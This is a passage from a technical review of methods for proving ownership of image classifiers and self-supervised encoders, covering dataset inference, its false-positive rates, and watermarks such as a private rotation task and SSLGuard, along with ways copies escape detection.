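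The false accusation grew stronger as the test used more private images, up to 100. If the accusation had arisen by chance, extra images would have tended to weaken it. The private images must therefore have differed consistently from the public ones, at least as measured by the scoring network, the small network that the owner trains to tell the two groups apart.

The team tried to fix that network in two ways. Adding images from the innocent half to its public examples left the p-value at about 10⁻¹¹, and increasing its layers from two to four left it at about 10⁻⁷. They call the problem open.

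### The linear formula

Maini and colleagues' proof uses a linear model in which each input has a useful part, which reveals its class, and $D$ further coordinates of pure noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Training adds every example's noise to the classifier's weights, so a training example's noise matches part of those weights. This raises the example's margin, which measures how firmly the classifier puts it in the right class, by $D\sigma^2$ on average compared with a new example.

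Szyller and colleagues used the same model to work out how often a judge would accuse an innocent classifier. The judge averages the margins of $k$ private and $k$ public examples and makes an accusation if the difference is more than half of $D\sigma^2$. The probability of a false accusation is then

$$P = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{kD}}{2\sqrt{2m}}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of examples in the training set, and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below $z$.

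With $m = 50{,}000$ and $D = 10$, the denominator is about 632. For ten private examples, the numerator is 10, the fraction is 0.016, and the probability of a false accusation is 0.49, hardly better than a coin toss. For 10,000 examples, the fraction is 0.5 and the probability is 0.31. If the owner shows the judge all 50,000, the probability is still 0.13.

More noise coordinates (a larger $D$) make the training trace easier to detect, but they also obscure the useful part of the input. The team proved that, with a weak signal and a certain minimum of noise, a two-class classifier can be at most 99.9% accurate with $D = 10$ and at most 62% accurate with $D = 1{,}000$. An owner therefore can't have both a good classifier and a test that is reliable with few examples.

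The 0.49 depends on the judge's halfway threshold, which makes false accusations and missed copies equally likely. In the same model, a t-test at the 0.05 level would hold false accusations to about 5% however few examples the judge used, but with ten examples it would catch only about 5.3% of real copies. The formula shows that ten examples contain almost no evidence in this setting, so a judge can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

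The formula doesn't explain the CIFAR-10 result. Under the formula, false accusations become rarer as the owner reveals more examples, but in the experiment, confidence in the accusation grew.

### The theorem for deeper networks

The team's other theorem covers networks with several layers. For an image $x$ and a classifier $f$, let the margin $p(f,x)$ be the score for the right class minus the highest score for any other class. If $f_V$ is the victim and $f_I$ an independently trained classifier, then with probability at least one half

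$$\left|\,E\big(p(f_V,x) - p(f_I,x)\big)\right| \le \epsilon$$

for a small bound $\epsilon$. The number of private images doesn't appear. Szyller and colleagues conclude that the test will produce false positives with probability at least one half, however many images the owner reveals.

The theorem assumes that both training sets come from the same distribution, that inputs have limited size, and that the two networks have the same feed-forward architecture with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. The proof also treats each trained network as a copy of one common network with small random changes to its weights. This is a strong assumption, because networks trained from different random starting points usually end up with very different weights.

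It is also doubtful that similar margins would lead to false accusations. The innocent network has seen neither the private nor the public images, so if both sets are random draws from one source, its average margins on them should match. If the victim's margins are nearly the same as the innocent network's, the victim has no gap between private and public images either. The test would then have no gap to detect in any model, which is a serious failure but a different one from accusing innocent models.

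The half-split experiment is better evidence than either theorem because it used the original code, ordinary image classifiers and the kind of competitor an owner could easily encounter.

### Why a random split should protect innocent encoders

The classifier test scores the suspect with a network trained on the victim. In the density test, the arbitrator fits a new mixture model to each suspect and takes only a few settings from the victim.

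If the owner split the images at random before training the victim, the held-back private images, the unseen images, and the images the arbitrator uses to fit the mixture are three random samples from the same set. An encoder that was not trained on any of the owner's images doesn't depend on which sample an image ended up in. Its average log-likelihoods on the held-back private images and the unseen images should therefore differ only by chance, and the t-test should flag it about 5% of the time at the 0.05 level.

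This argument holds however similar the innocent encoder's training images are to the owner's. Szyller and colleagues describe two companies that buy data from one vendor, which generates a separate synthetic set for each from the same distribution. They expect dataset inference to fail in this case. With the density test and a random split, the second company's encoder should be as safe from a false accusation as one trained on house numbers, as long as the two sets share no images.

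The same symmetry should protect classifiers, provided that the scoring network was trained on different images from those in the test. It must have failed in the half-split experiment, but the team did not establish why. The scoring network may have learned how the victim handles particular images, and the innocent classifier, trained on similar images, may handle them similarly. The density test does not use a scoring network, so it would not have this problem.

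A false-positive rate of 5% is an average over possible random splits, but an owner gets only one. If the private side happens to receive slightly more typical pictures, the split would count against many innocent suspects at once, because competent encoders tend to place typical pictures in crowded regions. For example, if the t-values of two innocent encoders have a correlation of 0.5, the chance of flagging the second rises from 5% to about 24% once the test has flagged the first. The arbitrator can't redraw the split, because the victim has already trained on one side of it, but can check for an unlucky split by running the test on several encoders of known origin.

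The experiments provide less evidence on this than the argument does. Dziedzic and colleagues trained all their independent encoders on datasets other than the victim's, so they never tested one trained on the other half of the same collection. Xie and colleagues did when they repeated the density test. It cleared 20 innocent CIFAR-10 encoders, ten of which had been trained on the other random half of the training set. With only ten such encoders, a true false-positive rate of up to 26% would still be compatible with that result. The result is also less impressive because the test, as they ran it, missed most of the stolen encoders.

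### Where the protection fails

The symmetry disappears if the split isn't random, for example because the owner sorted the images by date or source before training. Even a tiny resulting difference can lead to a false accusation. Suppose an arbitrator compares 100,000 private images with 50,000 unseen ones. If the average log-likelihoods differ by 0.009 standard deviations for a reason unrelated to theft, the test will flag an innocent encoder about half the time. A difference of 0.03 standard deviations gives an expected p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

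The hard case for dataset inference is an innocent encoder trained on similar pictures. A competitor's encoder trained on dogs may respond to a slight change in how photographers framed their dogs, while an encoder trained on house numbers may not.

One remedy is to measure the same difference in models known to be innocent. If the private images are slightly easier or more typical, a reference model should show a gap too, and the arbitrator can check whether the suspect's gap is larger. Xie and colleagues include this comparison in their method. *Membership is Ownership* (2026) does something similar for diffusion models, which generate images. The owner must show both that the suspect responds to the private training images and that it differs from public reference models, with a p-value below 10⁻⁶ for each. The comparison with reference models, rather than the strict cutoff, has to account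 for ordinary differences between the images, and it can do so only if those models are sensitive to the same things as the suspect.

A better split can't prevent a false accusation when a competitor has lawfully trained on some of the owner's supposedly private images, and the overlap needn't be large. In the cats-and-boats example from the previous section, 10,000 images in each group gave an expected t of 9.5 for an encoder trained on all the private images. For an encoder lawfully trained on a random fifth of them, the expected t would be about 1.8, for a p-value of about 0.04. Testing more images would strengthen the false accusation. An owner can reduce this risk by removing public images and their near-duplicates from the private set before the test, but only with good enough records of where each image came from.

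### A claim about encoders that rests on classifiers

*ArmSSL* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which proposes an encoder watermark, states that the density test has high false-positive rates when an independent encoder has trained on similarly distributed data. It cites *Explanation as a Watermark* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) for this finding.

The cited paper offers little support for it. In their background section, Shao and colleagues mention the 2021 test and the density test, and say in one sentence that recent studies have shown dataset inference may make misjudgments. They give no false-positive rate there and don't mention similar training data. As evidence, they cite a paper by Li and colleagues on verifying "embedded external features", presented at the AAAI conference in early 2022. The density test came out later that year, so that paper can't include a test of it.

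The half-split experiment showed high false-positive rates for the classifier version of dataset inference. For encoders, the closest evidence is Xie and colleagues' test of ten innocent encoders, which suggests that false-positive rates are not high. Jiang and colleagues may still be right when owners use imperfect splits, as most owners probably would.

### Trained on the owner's data, or copied from the owner's encoder?

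A fully effective density test would flag all four kinds of suspect below, but only the last two are copies of the owner's encoder.

| How the suspect came about | Did it train on the owner's images? | Is it a copy of the owner's encoder? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch on the same public or licensed images | Yes | No |
| Trained from scratch on stolen images | Yes | No |
| Direct copy | Yes, when the owner trained the original | Yes |
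| Extracted copy, made with other images as queries | No, only indirectly through the victim's embeddings | Yes |

Xie and colleagues set out to prove only that an encoder trained on a given dataset. After contrastive training, an encoder should give more similar embeddings to two crops of an image it trained on than to two crops of a new one. For a set of images $X$ and $R$ random crops of each, the average similarity is

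$$S(X) = \frac{2}{|X|\,R(R-1)} \sum_{x \in X} \sum_{r<s} c\big(f(T_r(x)),\, f(T_s(x))\big)$$

where $T_r(x)$ is the $r$-th crop of image $x$, $f$ is the encoder, $|X|$ is the number of images and $c$ is cosine similarity. The team computes this for large crops, for small crops and for pairs of one large and one small. They also use a related score based on pairs of different images, whose similarity to each other should change less under cropping if the encoder trained on them.

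The tester calculates how much higher these scores are for the protected images than for images the suspect hasn't trained on. They then calculate the same gap for a "shadow" encoder, which has trained on neither set, and compare the two gaps with a one-sided paired t-test. The tester judges the suspect stolen only if its gap is larger than the shadow encoder's. If the protected images are easier to recognise from a crop, both encoders should have a gap, and the comparison should remove much of it.

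In the team's experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, this method made no errors, even on innocent encoders trained on the other half of the data. It used about 0.1% of ImageNet's training images and took just under five minutes, compared with nearly three hours for the density test. It also flagged all ten published ImageNet encoders that the density test had missed, with p-values of 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴.

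Those ten encoders show why such a test can't prove that somebody copied an encoder. All of them were trained directly on ImageNet, using six different methods. If ImageNet were one company's collection and one of the ten were its encoder, the test would correctly detect that the other nine had been trained on the company's data. An owner who took that as proof that the encoders were stolen would be wrong about all nine. Jiang and colleagues reject the method as a way to protect encoders because the gap appears in every model trained on the dataset.

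The density test has the same limitation, so an owner who alleges encoder theft also needs evidence that nobody else had the private images. The cosine score of Dziedzic and colleagues could help distinguish a copied encoder from one that only shares training data, unless the thief has shuffled the output.

The training method also limits the data-ownership test. Xie and colleagues report that it doesn't work well on masked image models, and their follow-up paper on those models replaces the crop comparison with a measure of how hard the embeddings are to reconstruct. Neither test was designed for current encoders like DINOv2, which combines a masked-image objective with one that compares whole images.

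### Copies that escape

A thief can also change a model so that the test no longer detects it. Szyller and colleagues studied a thief who steals the training data and uses adversarial training, a standard method that makes a classifier's answers more stable when an image changes slightly. This interferes with the 2021 test, which measures how much an image must change before the classifier's answer does.

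With ten private images and five runs, the test gave p-values of 0.15 for the stolen CIFAR-10 classifier and 0.43 for the CIFAR-100 one. Both results are inconclusive, so the thief would escape. Evading the test reduced accuracy from 92% to 86% on CIFAR-10 and from 73% to 60% on CIFAR-100. The thief still escaped when the team made larger changes to the images during the test, using up to four times the usual number of steps.

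A loss of six points might be tolerable, but 13 would ruin many products. The team notes that newer forms of adversarial training reduce accuracy less, and that a thief with more data might recover some of the loss. They argue that someone extracting a copy could use the same defence, but they didn't test this. They exclude direct copies because a thief who has only the weights may lack the data for this kind of training.

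The result doesn't carry over directly to encoders, because the density test doesn't measure distances to decision boundaries. But a more general worry still applies, because dataset inference relies on models fitting their training images a little too closely, and any training method that reduces this also reduces the evidence. Some of the extracted copies that Dziedzic and colleagues made were only just detectable before anyone tried to hide them, so a thief wouldn't have to weaken the evidence much to escape detection.

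An unaltered direct copy of an encoder returns the same embeddings as the victim, so it gets the same very low p-value. But a thief will often fine-tune the copy for a new purpose or prune it to reduce computation. The main experiments of Dziedzic and colleagues include extracted copies and disguised outputs, but no fine-tuned or pruned direct copies.

The *ArmSSL* paper might seem to fill this gap. In an appendix, Jiang and colleagues compare their watermark with a method they label "Dziedzic et al." on a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR-10. The rival method had a p-value of 1.67 × 10⁻²⁵ on the untouched encoder. After fine-tuning on any of three datasets, it had a p-value of 1.00, so the ownership evidence was gone. Pruning had the same effect. (The table gives the share of pruned weights as 70% and the text as 75%.)

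That comparison tested a watermark from the earlier paper on model extraction by Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues, not the density test. The watermark is embedded by training the encoder to recognise how an image has been rotated. The result counts against using that watermark to detect altered direct copies, and adding it lowered the encoder's accuracy by nearly 15 points in this experiment. The comparison provides no evidence about how well the density test works after fine-tuning or pruning.

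Xie and colleagues tried their data-ownership test after fine-tuning. They added a classifier to an encoder trained on ImageNet, then trained the whole network on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 for up to 200 passes through the data. Although the tester saw only class probabilities, every p-value was between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻³. This is encouraging for owners, because the density test needs embeddings, which a thief who offers only a classifier doesn't expose.

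These experiments multiplied every gap that pointed towards guilt by five and left the others unchanged. Suppose an innocent model's gaps follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation $s$. The adjustment raises their average from 0 to about $1.6s$. The shadow encoder gets the same adjustment, so the increases cancel if both models' gaps vary equally. If the suspect's gaps vary more, an innocent suspect can look guilty. The fine-tuning results include only guilty classifiers, so they don't show how often that happens.

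The same team tested whether a data thief could hide by training with differential privacy, which limits how much a model can learn from any single image. Dataset inference still found evidence of theft. The largest change was for one SimCLR encoder, whose p-value rose from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻¹⁴. But the team used a privacy parameter of 50, so loose that the formal guarantee means very little. A stricter setting would probably hide more of the evidence and reduce accuracy further.

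Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evading Data Provenance in Deep Neural Networks*, tested an attack on eleven methods for proving that an image classifier had trained on a protected dataset. The attack defeated all eleven with a moderate amount of computing, and the resulting classifiers were more accurate than those from nine earlier attacks. Zhu and colleagues argue that developers had been testing their methods against attacks that were too weak, such as simple fine-tuning. They studied classifiers, so the density test could do better or worse, but surviving fine-tuning is weak evidence that a method can catch a determined thief.

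## Watermarks meant to pass into extracted copies: private rotation prediction and SSLGuard

An owner can avoid relying on private training images by putting a watermark in the encoder. The watermark is usually a secret response to images that carry a trigger pattern, so someone who copies the encoder by sending it only ordinary images never sees that response.

Such watermarks often disappear during extraction. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) reports extracting watermarked classifiers, including ordinary neural networks, on four datasets. The copies agreed closely with the victims on normal inputs, but in every configuration their responses to the triggers matched the secret responses no more often than chance. *T2S* (2026) offers a likely reason. If a network learns the watermark as a separate feature, the neurons that respond to triggers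 may not be the ones that handle normal images, so ordinary queries never involve them.

Two schemes from 2022 tried to make an encoder's watermark carry over to extracted copies. Dziedzic and colleagues put a private signal into all of the encoder's embeddings, so a copier collects it with every query. In SSLGuard, Cong and colleagues still used a trigger, but they simulated the theft during watermarking and adjusted the trigger until it also worked on the simulated copy.

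### A private rotation task

SimCLR trains an encoder to ignore cropping, mirroring, blurring and changes of colour. Dziedzic and colleagues, in their extraction paper, suggest that the owner choose one more alteration, keep it secret, and train the encoder to record it in its embeddings. They chose rotation. For each training image they make two views, one rotated by an angle between 0° and 180° and the other by an angle between 180° and 360°. A two-layer network, the augmentation predictor, predicts from an embedding which of the two ranges the angle is in. They train the encoder on this task and the contrastive loss together, so its embeddings need to contain this information.

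To test a suspect, the owner rotates some training images in the same way and runs the suspect's embeddings through the predictor. The predictor should be right about 50% of the time on an independent encoder, and it was on the one the team tested. The table shows the range of its accuracy on extracted copies, in per cent, as the number of queries rose from 10,000 to 70,000 (SVHN) or 50,000 (CIFAR-10). Each of the three rows covers a different loss that a copier might use to match the victim's embeddings.

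| Copying loss | SVHN queries | CIFAR-10 queries | CIFAR-10 queries, with rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 55.4–58.8 | 54.6–62.7 | 73.8–76.5 |
| Soft nearest neighbour | 54.5–59.5 | 56.5–63.9 | 74.5–78.5 |
| InfoNCE | 55.8–59.0 | 57.0–62.3 | 56.9–63.2 |

The watermark reaches every copy, but only weakly unless the copier rotates the query images. Even with rotation, the watermark hardly gets stronger in copies made with the InfoNCE loss. Using more CIFAR-10 queries tends to strengthen it, while the scores with SVHN queries vary without a clear trend.

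Averaging makes up for the weak signal, as it did in dataset inference. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the t-test gave a p-value of 6.34 × 10⁻¹⁴ after 10,000 queries and 1.27 × 10⁻²¹ after 50,000. For SVHN, the p-values were 2.59 × 10⁻¹¹ and 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. The published t-values and p-values fit a two-sided comparison between two groups of 30 measurements. Each measurement must be an average over many images, because 30 single guesses per group couldn't separate 57% from 50% so clearly.

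These p-values show that a copy differs from the independent encoder used for comparison. The false-positive rate depends on how much independent encoders differ from each other, which the p-values don't measure. At the precision of the 10,000-query CIFAR-10 test, an innocent encoder that scored 53% would get a p-value of about 0.0001.

There is some reason to expect innocent encoders to stay close to 50%. Turning a picture 90° clockwise and then mirroring it gives the same result as mirroring it and then turning it 90° anticlockwise. An encoder that ignores mirroring therefore can't distinguish rotations in one half of the circle from those in the other, at least on pictures that are equally likely to face left or right. SimCLR trains encoders to ignore mirroring, but not all encoders are trained this way. Some learn by predicting rotations, which Dziedzic and colleagues mention as a standard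 self-supervised task. The owner's predictor would probably fail on such an encoder, because the encoder would represent rotation in different coordinates, but the team didn't test one.

The same geometry is also a problem for the owner, because the victim trained on mirrored views too, and the contrastive loss pushed it to discard the information that the rotation task needed. Jiang and colleagues blame a conflict of this kind for the large accuracy loss in their retest. Dziedzic and colleagues had said the watermark did not harm downstream performance, but published no comparison between encoders with and without it.

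They stated two assumptions explicitly. Independent encoders must not contain the same rotation signal, and the thief must not be able to guess the private task and remove its trace without more or less training from scratch. They thought removal was unlikely to succeed but left a full study to later work. In Jiang and colleagues' retest, fine-tuning on as few as 1,000 images removed the watermark from a direct copy, with no need to guess the private task. Neither team fine-tuned an extracted copy and retested it.

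### The failure of loss values

In the same paper, Dziedzic and colleagues found that loss values are too weak a signal for dataset inference on encoders. The tester runs an image and its altered views through the encoder and the projection head from training, then measures how far apart the results are. If the encoder has overfitted, the views of its training images should lie closer together than those of new images.

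In four tests on self-supervised encoders, the p-values ranged from 0.79 to 1.0. The method was also unreliable on networks trained with labels, where only five of nine tests gave p-values below 0.05, though the lowest reached 10⁻⁵. All of these tests used a model's own training data, which should be easier than detecting an extracted copy.

One of the results for encoders seems to be reversed rather than just weak. With 1,024 ImageNet images, the t-value was −33.99, so the views of the training images were very consistently further apart than those of the unseen images. Xie and colleagues later got similar reversed results with the density test. An ordinary difference between ImageNet's training and test images could also explain this result, since the average gap was only 0.02.

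Raw distances between embeddings did no better. Dziedzic and colleagues trained a second CIFAR-10 encoder on the victim's data from a different random starting point, and its embeddings were on average 34.1 units from the victim's. After 50,000 queries, a copy made with the mean-squared-error loss was 14.6 units away, but a copy made with InfoNCE was 40 units away, further than the second encoder, which wasn't a copy. InfoNCE compares only the directions of vectors, so a copy can match the victim's directions well while its embeddings have different lengths.

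### SSLGuard's secret vector

Cong and colleagues fine-tune an already trained encoder to add the watermark. The owner keeps three things secret: a random vector $s$ of 256 numbers, a set of verification images, and a decoder, which is a small three-layer network that turns an embedding into a vector of 256 numbers.

To make the verification images, the owner takes 100 private photographs and covers 35% of each with the same trigger pattern:

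$$x_v = (1 - M)\circ x + M \circ T$$

Here $x$ is the photograph, $T$ is the trigger, $M$ is a mask that is 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere, and $\circ$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The watermarked encoder's embeddings of these images should decode to vectors that point nearly the same way as $s$, while any other encoder's embeddings should decode to vectors unrelated to $s$.

The test counts how many do. For a suspect encoder $E$ and decoder $G$, the watermark rate is the share of verification images for which

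$$\cos\big(G(E(x_v)),\, s\big) > 0.5$$

The owner calls the suspect a copy if the watermark rate is above 0.5, so more than 50 of the 100 images must pass.

### What a cosine of 0.5 means in 256 dimensions

Two random directions can easily be close to each other in a plane, but they almost never are in a space with hundreds of dimensions. If $s$ points along the first coordinate axis, its cosine with a random vector of length 1 is that vector's first coordinate. The squares of all $n$ coordinates add up to 1, and all coordinates have the same distribution, so each square averages $1/n$. The cosine averages 0 by symmetry, so its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{n}$.

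For $n = 256$ the standard deviation is 1/16, or 0.0625, so a typical random vector makes an angle between 86° and 94° with the secret one. SSLGuard's threshold of 0.5 corresponds to 60° and is eight standard deviations above the average.

| Cosine threshold | Angle | Chance that one random vector passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84° | 0.055 |
| 0.2 | 78° | 0.0006 |
| 0.3 | 73° | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.5 | 60° | 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

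The protection depends on the number of dimensions as much as on the threshold. If the secret vector had only 16 numbers, a random vector would pass the 0.5 threshold about 2% of the time.

The 100 verification images share a trigger and a decoder, so they aren't independent trials. But if each image has a 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ chance of passing, the chance that more than half pass is at most twice that, about 10⁻¹⁷, even if all the images always pass or fail together. That is low enough that an owner could test every encoder ever made without expecting a false accusation.

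But this calculation assumes that an independent encoder's decoded vectors point in random directions, and they may not. The owner trained the decoder to output $s$ for certain inputs, so it might also output vectors that point towards $s$ when it receives embeddings from somebody else's encoder. The real false-positive rate depends on how often that happens, so someone has to measure it.

Cong and colleagues measured the false-positive rate on very few encoders. The watermark rate was 0.00 for all three original encoders, made with SimCLR, MoCo v2 and BYOL, but the decoder had been explicitly trained not to output $s$ for those encoders. A better check is their experiment with mismatched keys, which used the secrets from each watermarked encoder to test the other two. All six combinations gave 0.00. Even if the six were independent, a true false-positive rate of up to 39% would be compatible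 with that result at 95% confidence. The true rate is probably far lower, but the evidence for that comes from the geometry rather than the experiments.

### The training losses and the shadow encoder

SSLGuard involves three encoders. The original encoder $F$ stays fixed. The watermarked encoder $F_*$ starts as a copy of $F$ and is the one that the owner will sell access to. The shadow encoder $F_s$ plays the part of a thief's extracted copy. Cong and colleagues build the training from three losses. The first is low when decoded vectors point towards the secret one:

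$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{corr}}(D, E) = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \cos\big(G(E(x)),\, s\big)$$

A second loss pushes the average cosine towards 0:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{uncorr}}(D, E) = \left(\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \cos\big(G(E(x)),\, s\big)\right)^{2}$$

The remaining loss makes two encoders give similar embeddings for the same images:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}(D, E', E'') = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \cos\big(E'(x),\, E''(x)\big)$$

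Let $D_v$ be the verification images and $D_t$ a set of ordinary ones. Each training step has three parts. First, the shadow encoder imitates the watermarked one on a set of ordinary query images $D_s$, as a thief would:

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}(D_s, F_*, F_s)$$

Next, the trigger and the decoder change together to reduce

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L}_{TD} ={}& \mathcal{L}_{\text{corr}}(D_v, F_*) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{corr}}(D_v, F_s) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{uncorr}}(D_v, F) \\ &+ \mathcal{L}_{\text{uncorr}}(D_t, F) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{uncorr}}(D_t, F_*) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{uncorr}}(D_t, F_s)\end{aligned}$$

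The top line asks for the secret vector from the watermarked and shadow encoders, but not from the original, when the image carries the trigger. The bottom line asks that ordinary images never produce it. Finally, the watermarked encoder changes to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}_w = \mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}(D_t, F, F_*) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{uncorr}}(D_t, F_*) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{corr}}(D_v, F_*)$$

so that it keeps giving nearly the original embeddings for ordinary images while responding to the trigger.

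The trigger starts as random noise, and training reshapes it until the decoder can also recover the secret vector from the shadow encoder. The shadow encoder never trains on an image with the trigger, so the trigger has to work through a response that a copy learns from ordinary images alone.

The watermark depends on the shadow encoder to pass into extracted copies. Cong and colleagues watermarked three encoders without one, and the owner could still verify the watermark in those encoders. In the copies extracted from them, the watermark rate was 0.00 for all three. The copy of the BYOL encoder still performed well, with 94.5% accuracy on STL-10. Designers of classifier watermarks have also used simulated theft, including in an earlier scheme described in *T2S*.

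The watermark has little effect on accuracy. SimCLR lost at most 0.9 percentage points on any of four tasks, while the changes for MoCo v2 ranged from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 1.6. Adding the watermark took between 10.7 and 17.5 hours on one A100 processor, or roughly $31 to $51 at the team's assumed price. In their dataset-inference paper, Dziedzic and colleagues object that an owner has to embed a watermark during training, and so must retrain a finished encoder to add one. This is true of their rotation task but not of SSLGuard.

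### SSLGuard on extracted copies

Cong and colleagues extracted copies of each watermarked encoder in three ways. The victim encoders were all ResNet-50 networks. The table gives the watermark rates of the copies.

| Copy | SimCLR | MoCo v2 | BYOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same architecture, same query images as the shadow encoder | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Larger architecture (ResNet-101), same query images | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
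| Same architecture, new query images | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Every copy's rate was far above the 0.5 needed for an accusation, a much clearer result than the 54% to 64% that most copies scored on the rotation task. Trigger size made little difference. Copies of the BYOL encoder had a rate of 0.99 when the trigger covered 5% of the image and 1.00 when it covered 50%.

However, the thefts were very similar to the simulated one. The shadow encoder was a ResNet-50 that learned from 50,000 unlabelled STL-10 images with a cosine loss. All the copies used the same loss, and those in the first row also used the same architecture and images. The "new" query images in the last row are the other half of the same STL-10 collection, which the team had split at random.

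Earlier in the paper, the team used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and traffic-sign images to copy encoders without watermarks. They left these images out of the watermark test because they wanted only the most effective query data. But the most effective query data depends on what the thief wants the encoder for. Copies of the BYOL encoder made with CIFAR-10 queries scored 81.4% on the CIFAR-10 task, compared with 76.9% for copies made with STL-10 queries. A thief who cared about that task would have used CIFAR-10 images, and it is unknown whether the watermark would pass into such a copy.

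The team also reports no watermark rate for copies of the original, unwatermarked encoder. Training forces the watermarked encoder to give almost the same embeddings as the original for ordinary images, so someone copying either one would learn from nearly identical outputs. If a copy of the original also decoded to the secret vector, the test couldn't show which version had been copied. An owner who had released the original openly and later sold access to a watermarked version might then accuse someone who had copied only the free one.

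### Attempts to remove the mark

A thief who suspects a watermark can try to remove it by altering the input images or the embeddings. When Cong and colleagues added random noise to the images, the watermark rate stayed at 1.00 for all three encoders. Noise in the embeddings lowered the rate but left it above 0.5, while accuracy on STL-10 fell from 94.0% to 90.5% across the range of noise they report. Cutting off decimal places in the embeddings removed the watermark only from the MoCo v2 encoder, and only when they kept no decimals. Accuracy on STL-10 was then 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes.

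Overwriting means adding a second SSLGuard watermark with new secrets. The original watermark kept a watermark rate of 1.00 in all three encoders, but the new one also scored between 0.98 and 1.00. The owner and the thief can then both pass the test on the same encoder, and the rate doesn't show whose secret came first.

Pruning came closest to defeating the watermark. Most pruned encoders kept a rate of 1.0, but the BYOL encoder fell to 0.50 when the team removed 40% of its weights. The team takes this as support for its threshold, but its formula requires a rate above 0.5, so the test would have missed this copy. The team suggests that an owner could lower the threshold because the clean encoders all scored 0. That suggestion would be safer if the team had tested more than a handful of independent encoders.

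The fine-tuning result is limited evidence that the watermark is robust. Cong and colleagues trained the pruned encoders to match the victim's embeddings again. Accuracy recovered, in one case from 91.7% to 95.4% on STL-10, and so did the watermark rate, as one would expect when a damaged copy is trained to imitate the watermarked original. A thief would more often fine-tune on new data for a new purpose, without the victim's embeddings, and these experiments don't cover that. They also don't cover a thief who looks for the trigger, which Jiang and colleagues later recovered with an existing detection tool.

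### Rearranged coordinates

Both watermarks need access to the suspect's embeddings, so neither works if the thief offers only a classifier. Both also rely on those embeddings keeping the victim's coordinates, because the predictor and the decoder are fixed networks that the owner trained on one layout, in which the 17th number, say, always carries the same information.

A thief can change that layout with the same disguises that Dziedzic and colleagues tried against the density test. Suppose the thief multiplies every embedding $h$ by an invertible matrix $A$ before returning it. A customer's linear classifier with weights $W$ loses nothing, because

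$$W h = (W A^{-1})(A h)$$

and ordinary training on the altered embeddings can find the weights $WA^{-1}$. The owner's decoder doesn't get retrained, so it receives $Ah$ where it expects $h$. Shuffling is the simplest example. If a thief randomly shuffles 2,048 coordinates, on average just one of them stays in its place.

In *Rotation, Scale, and Translation Resilient Black-box Fingerprinting for Intellectual Property Protection*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) analyzed three watermarks for text embeddings. In one, the owner reads each bit of a hidden message from the sign of $w \cdot e$, where $e$ is the embedding and $w$ is a fixed secret vector. After a random rotation of the whole embedding space, that product is as likely to be positive as negative, so about half the bits come out wrong, as they would with an unwatermarked encoder. A check against a fixed target vector similarly fails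 because the rotation moves the embeddings but not the target.

Disguising the embeddings by rotating, scaling and shifting them reduced performance very little in the experiments. When the task was to judge whether two photographs show the same person, accuracy fell from 98.23% to 98.12% for one encoder and from 98.78% to 98.70% for another. The losses on text were larger, up to 2.8 points.

They didn't analyse SSLGuard. Its decoder has several layers, so their algebra for a linear decoder doesn't carry over exactly, but the weakness looks the same. The decoder learned to produce the secret vector from particular combinations of coordinates, and a shuffle breaks up those combinations. I expect the watermark rate would fall to about 0 and the rotation predictor's accuracy to about 50%.

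Neither Cong and colleagues nor Dziedzic and colleagues tested this on their watermark, and Jiang and colleagues left it out when they retested the rotation watermark. This is surprising because shuffling is easier than the pruning and overwriting that Cong and colleagues did try. *Robust and Minimally Invasive Watermarking for EaaS* (2024) lists the ability to survive rearranged coordinates as one of the basic requirements for embedding watermarks.

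An owner might be able to undo the disguise. Zhang and colleagues calculate the rotation, scaling and shift that best align the victim's and the suspect's embeddings of the same images. They use this alignment to compare encoders without a watermark, but the owner of an SSLGuard encoder could apply it before running the decoder. A general linear map of 2,048 coordinates has about 4.2 million unknown entries, and each query supplies 2,048 equations, so a little over 2,000 varied images would be enough for an exact direct copy. An extracted copy would need more because it matches the victim only roughly.

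Alignment also makes an innocent encoder's embeddings look more like the victim's. The owner would have to fit the map only on ordinary images, excluding the verification images, and then remeasure the false-positive rate on independent encoders aligned the same way.

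## Watermarks read through a downstream classifier: Wu et al. and SSL-WM

If a thief offers only a classifier built on the stolen encoder, the owner can't use SSLGuard or the rotation task. But the owner can still send the suspect ordinary images, send the same images again with a trigger added, and compare the labels. The trigger has to move an image's embedding far enough to affect the labels of any classifier someone might build. Researchers have tried pushing the embeddings of triggered images away from their normal positions and, with more success, pulling them all together in one place.

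### Pushing triggered images away

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Watermarking Pre-trained Encoders in Contrastive Learning*, fine-tune a finished encoder so that it puts triggered images in the wrong place. They minimise

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big[\cos\big(f(x),\, f'(x^t)\big) - \eta\,\cos\big(f(x),\, f'(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $f$ is the original encoder, $f'$ is the watermarked one, $x$ is an image from the owner's training set $D$, and $x^t$ is the same image with the trigger. The loss falls as the triggered image's embedding turns away from the original embedding. It also falls as ordinary images keep their original embeddings, which keeps the encoder useful. The weight $\eta$ was 0.5.

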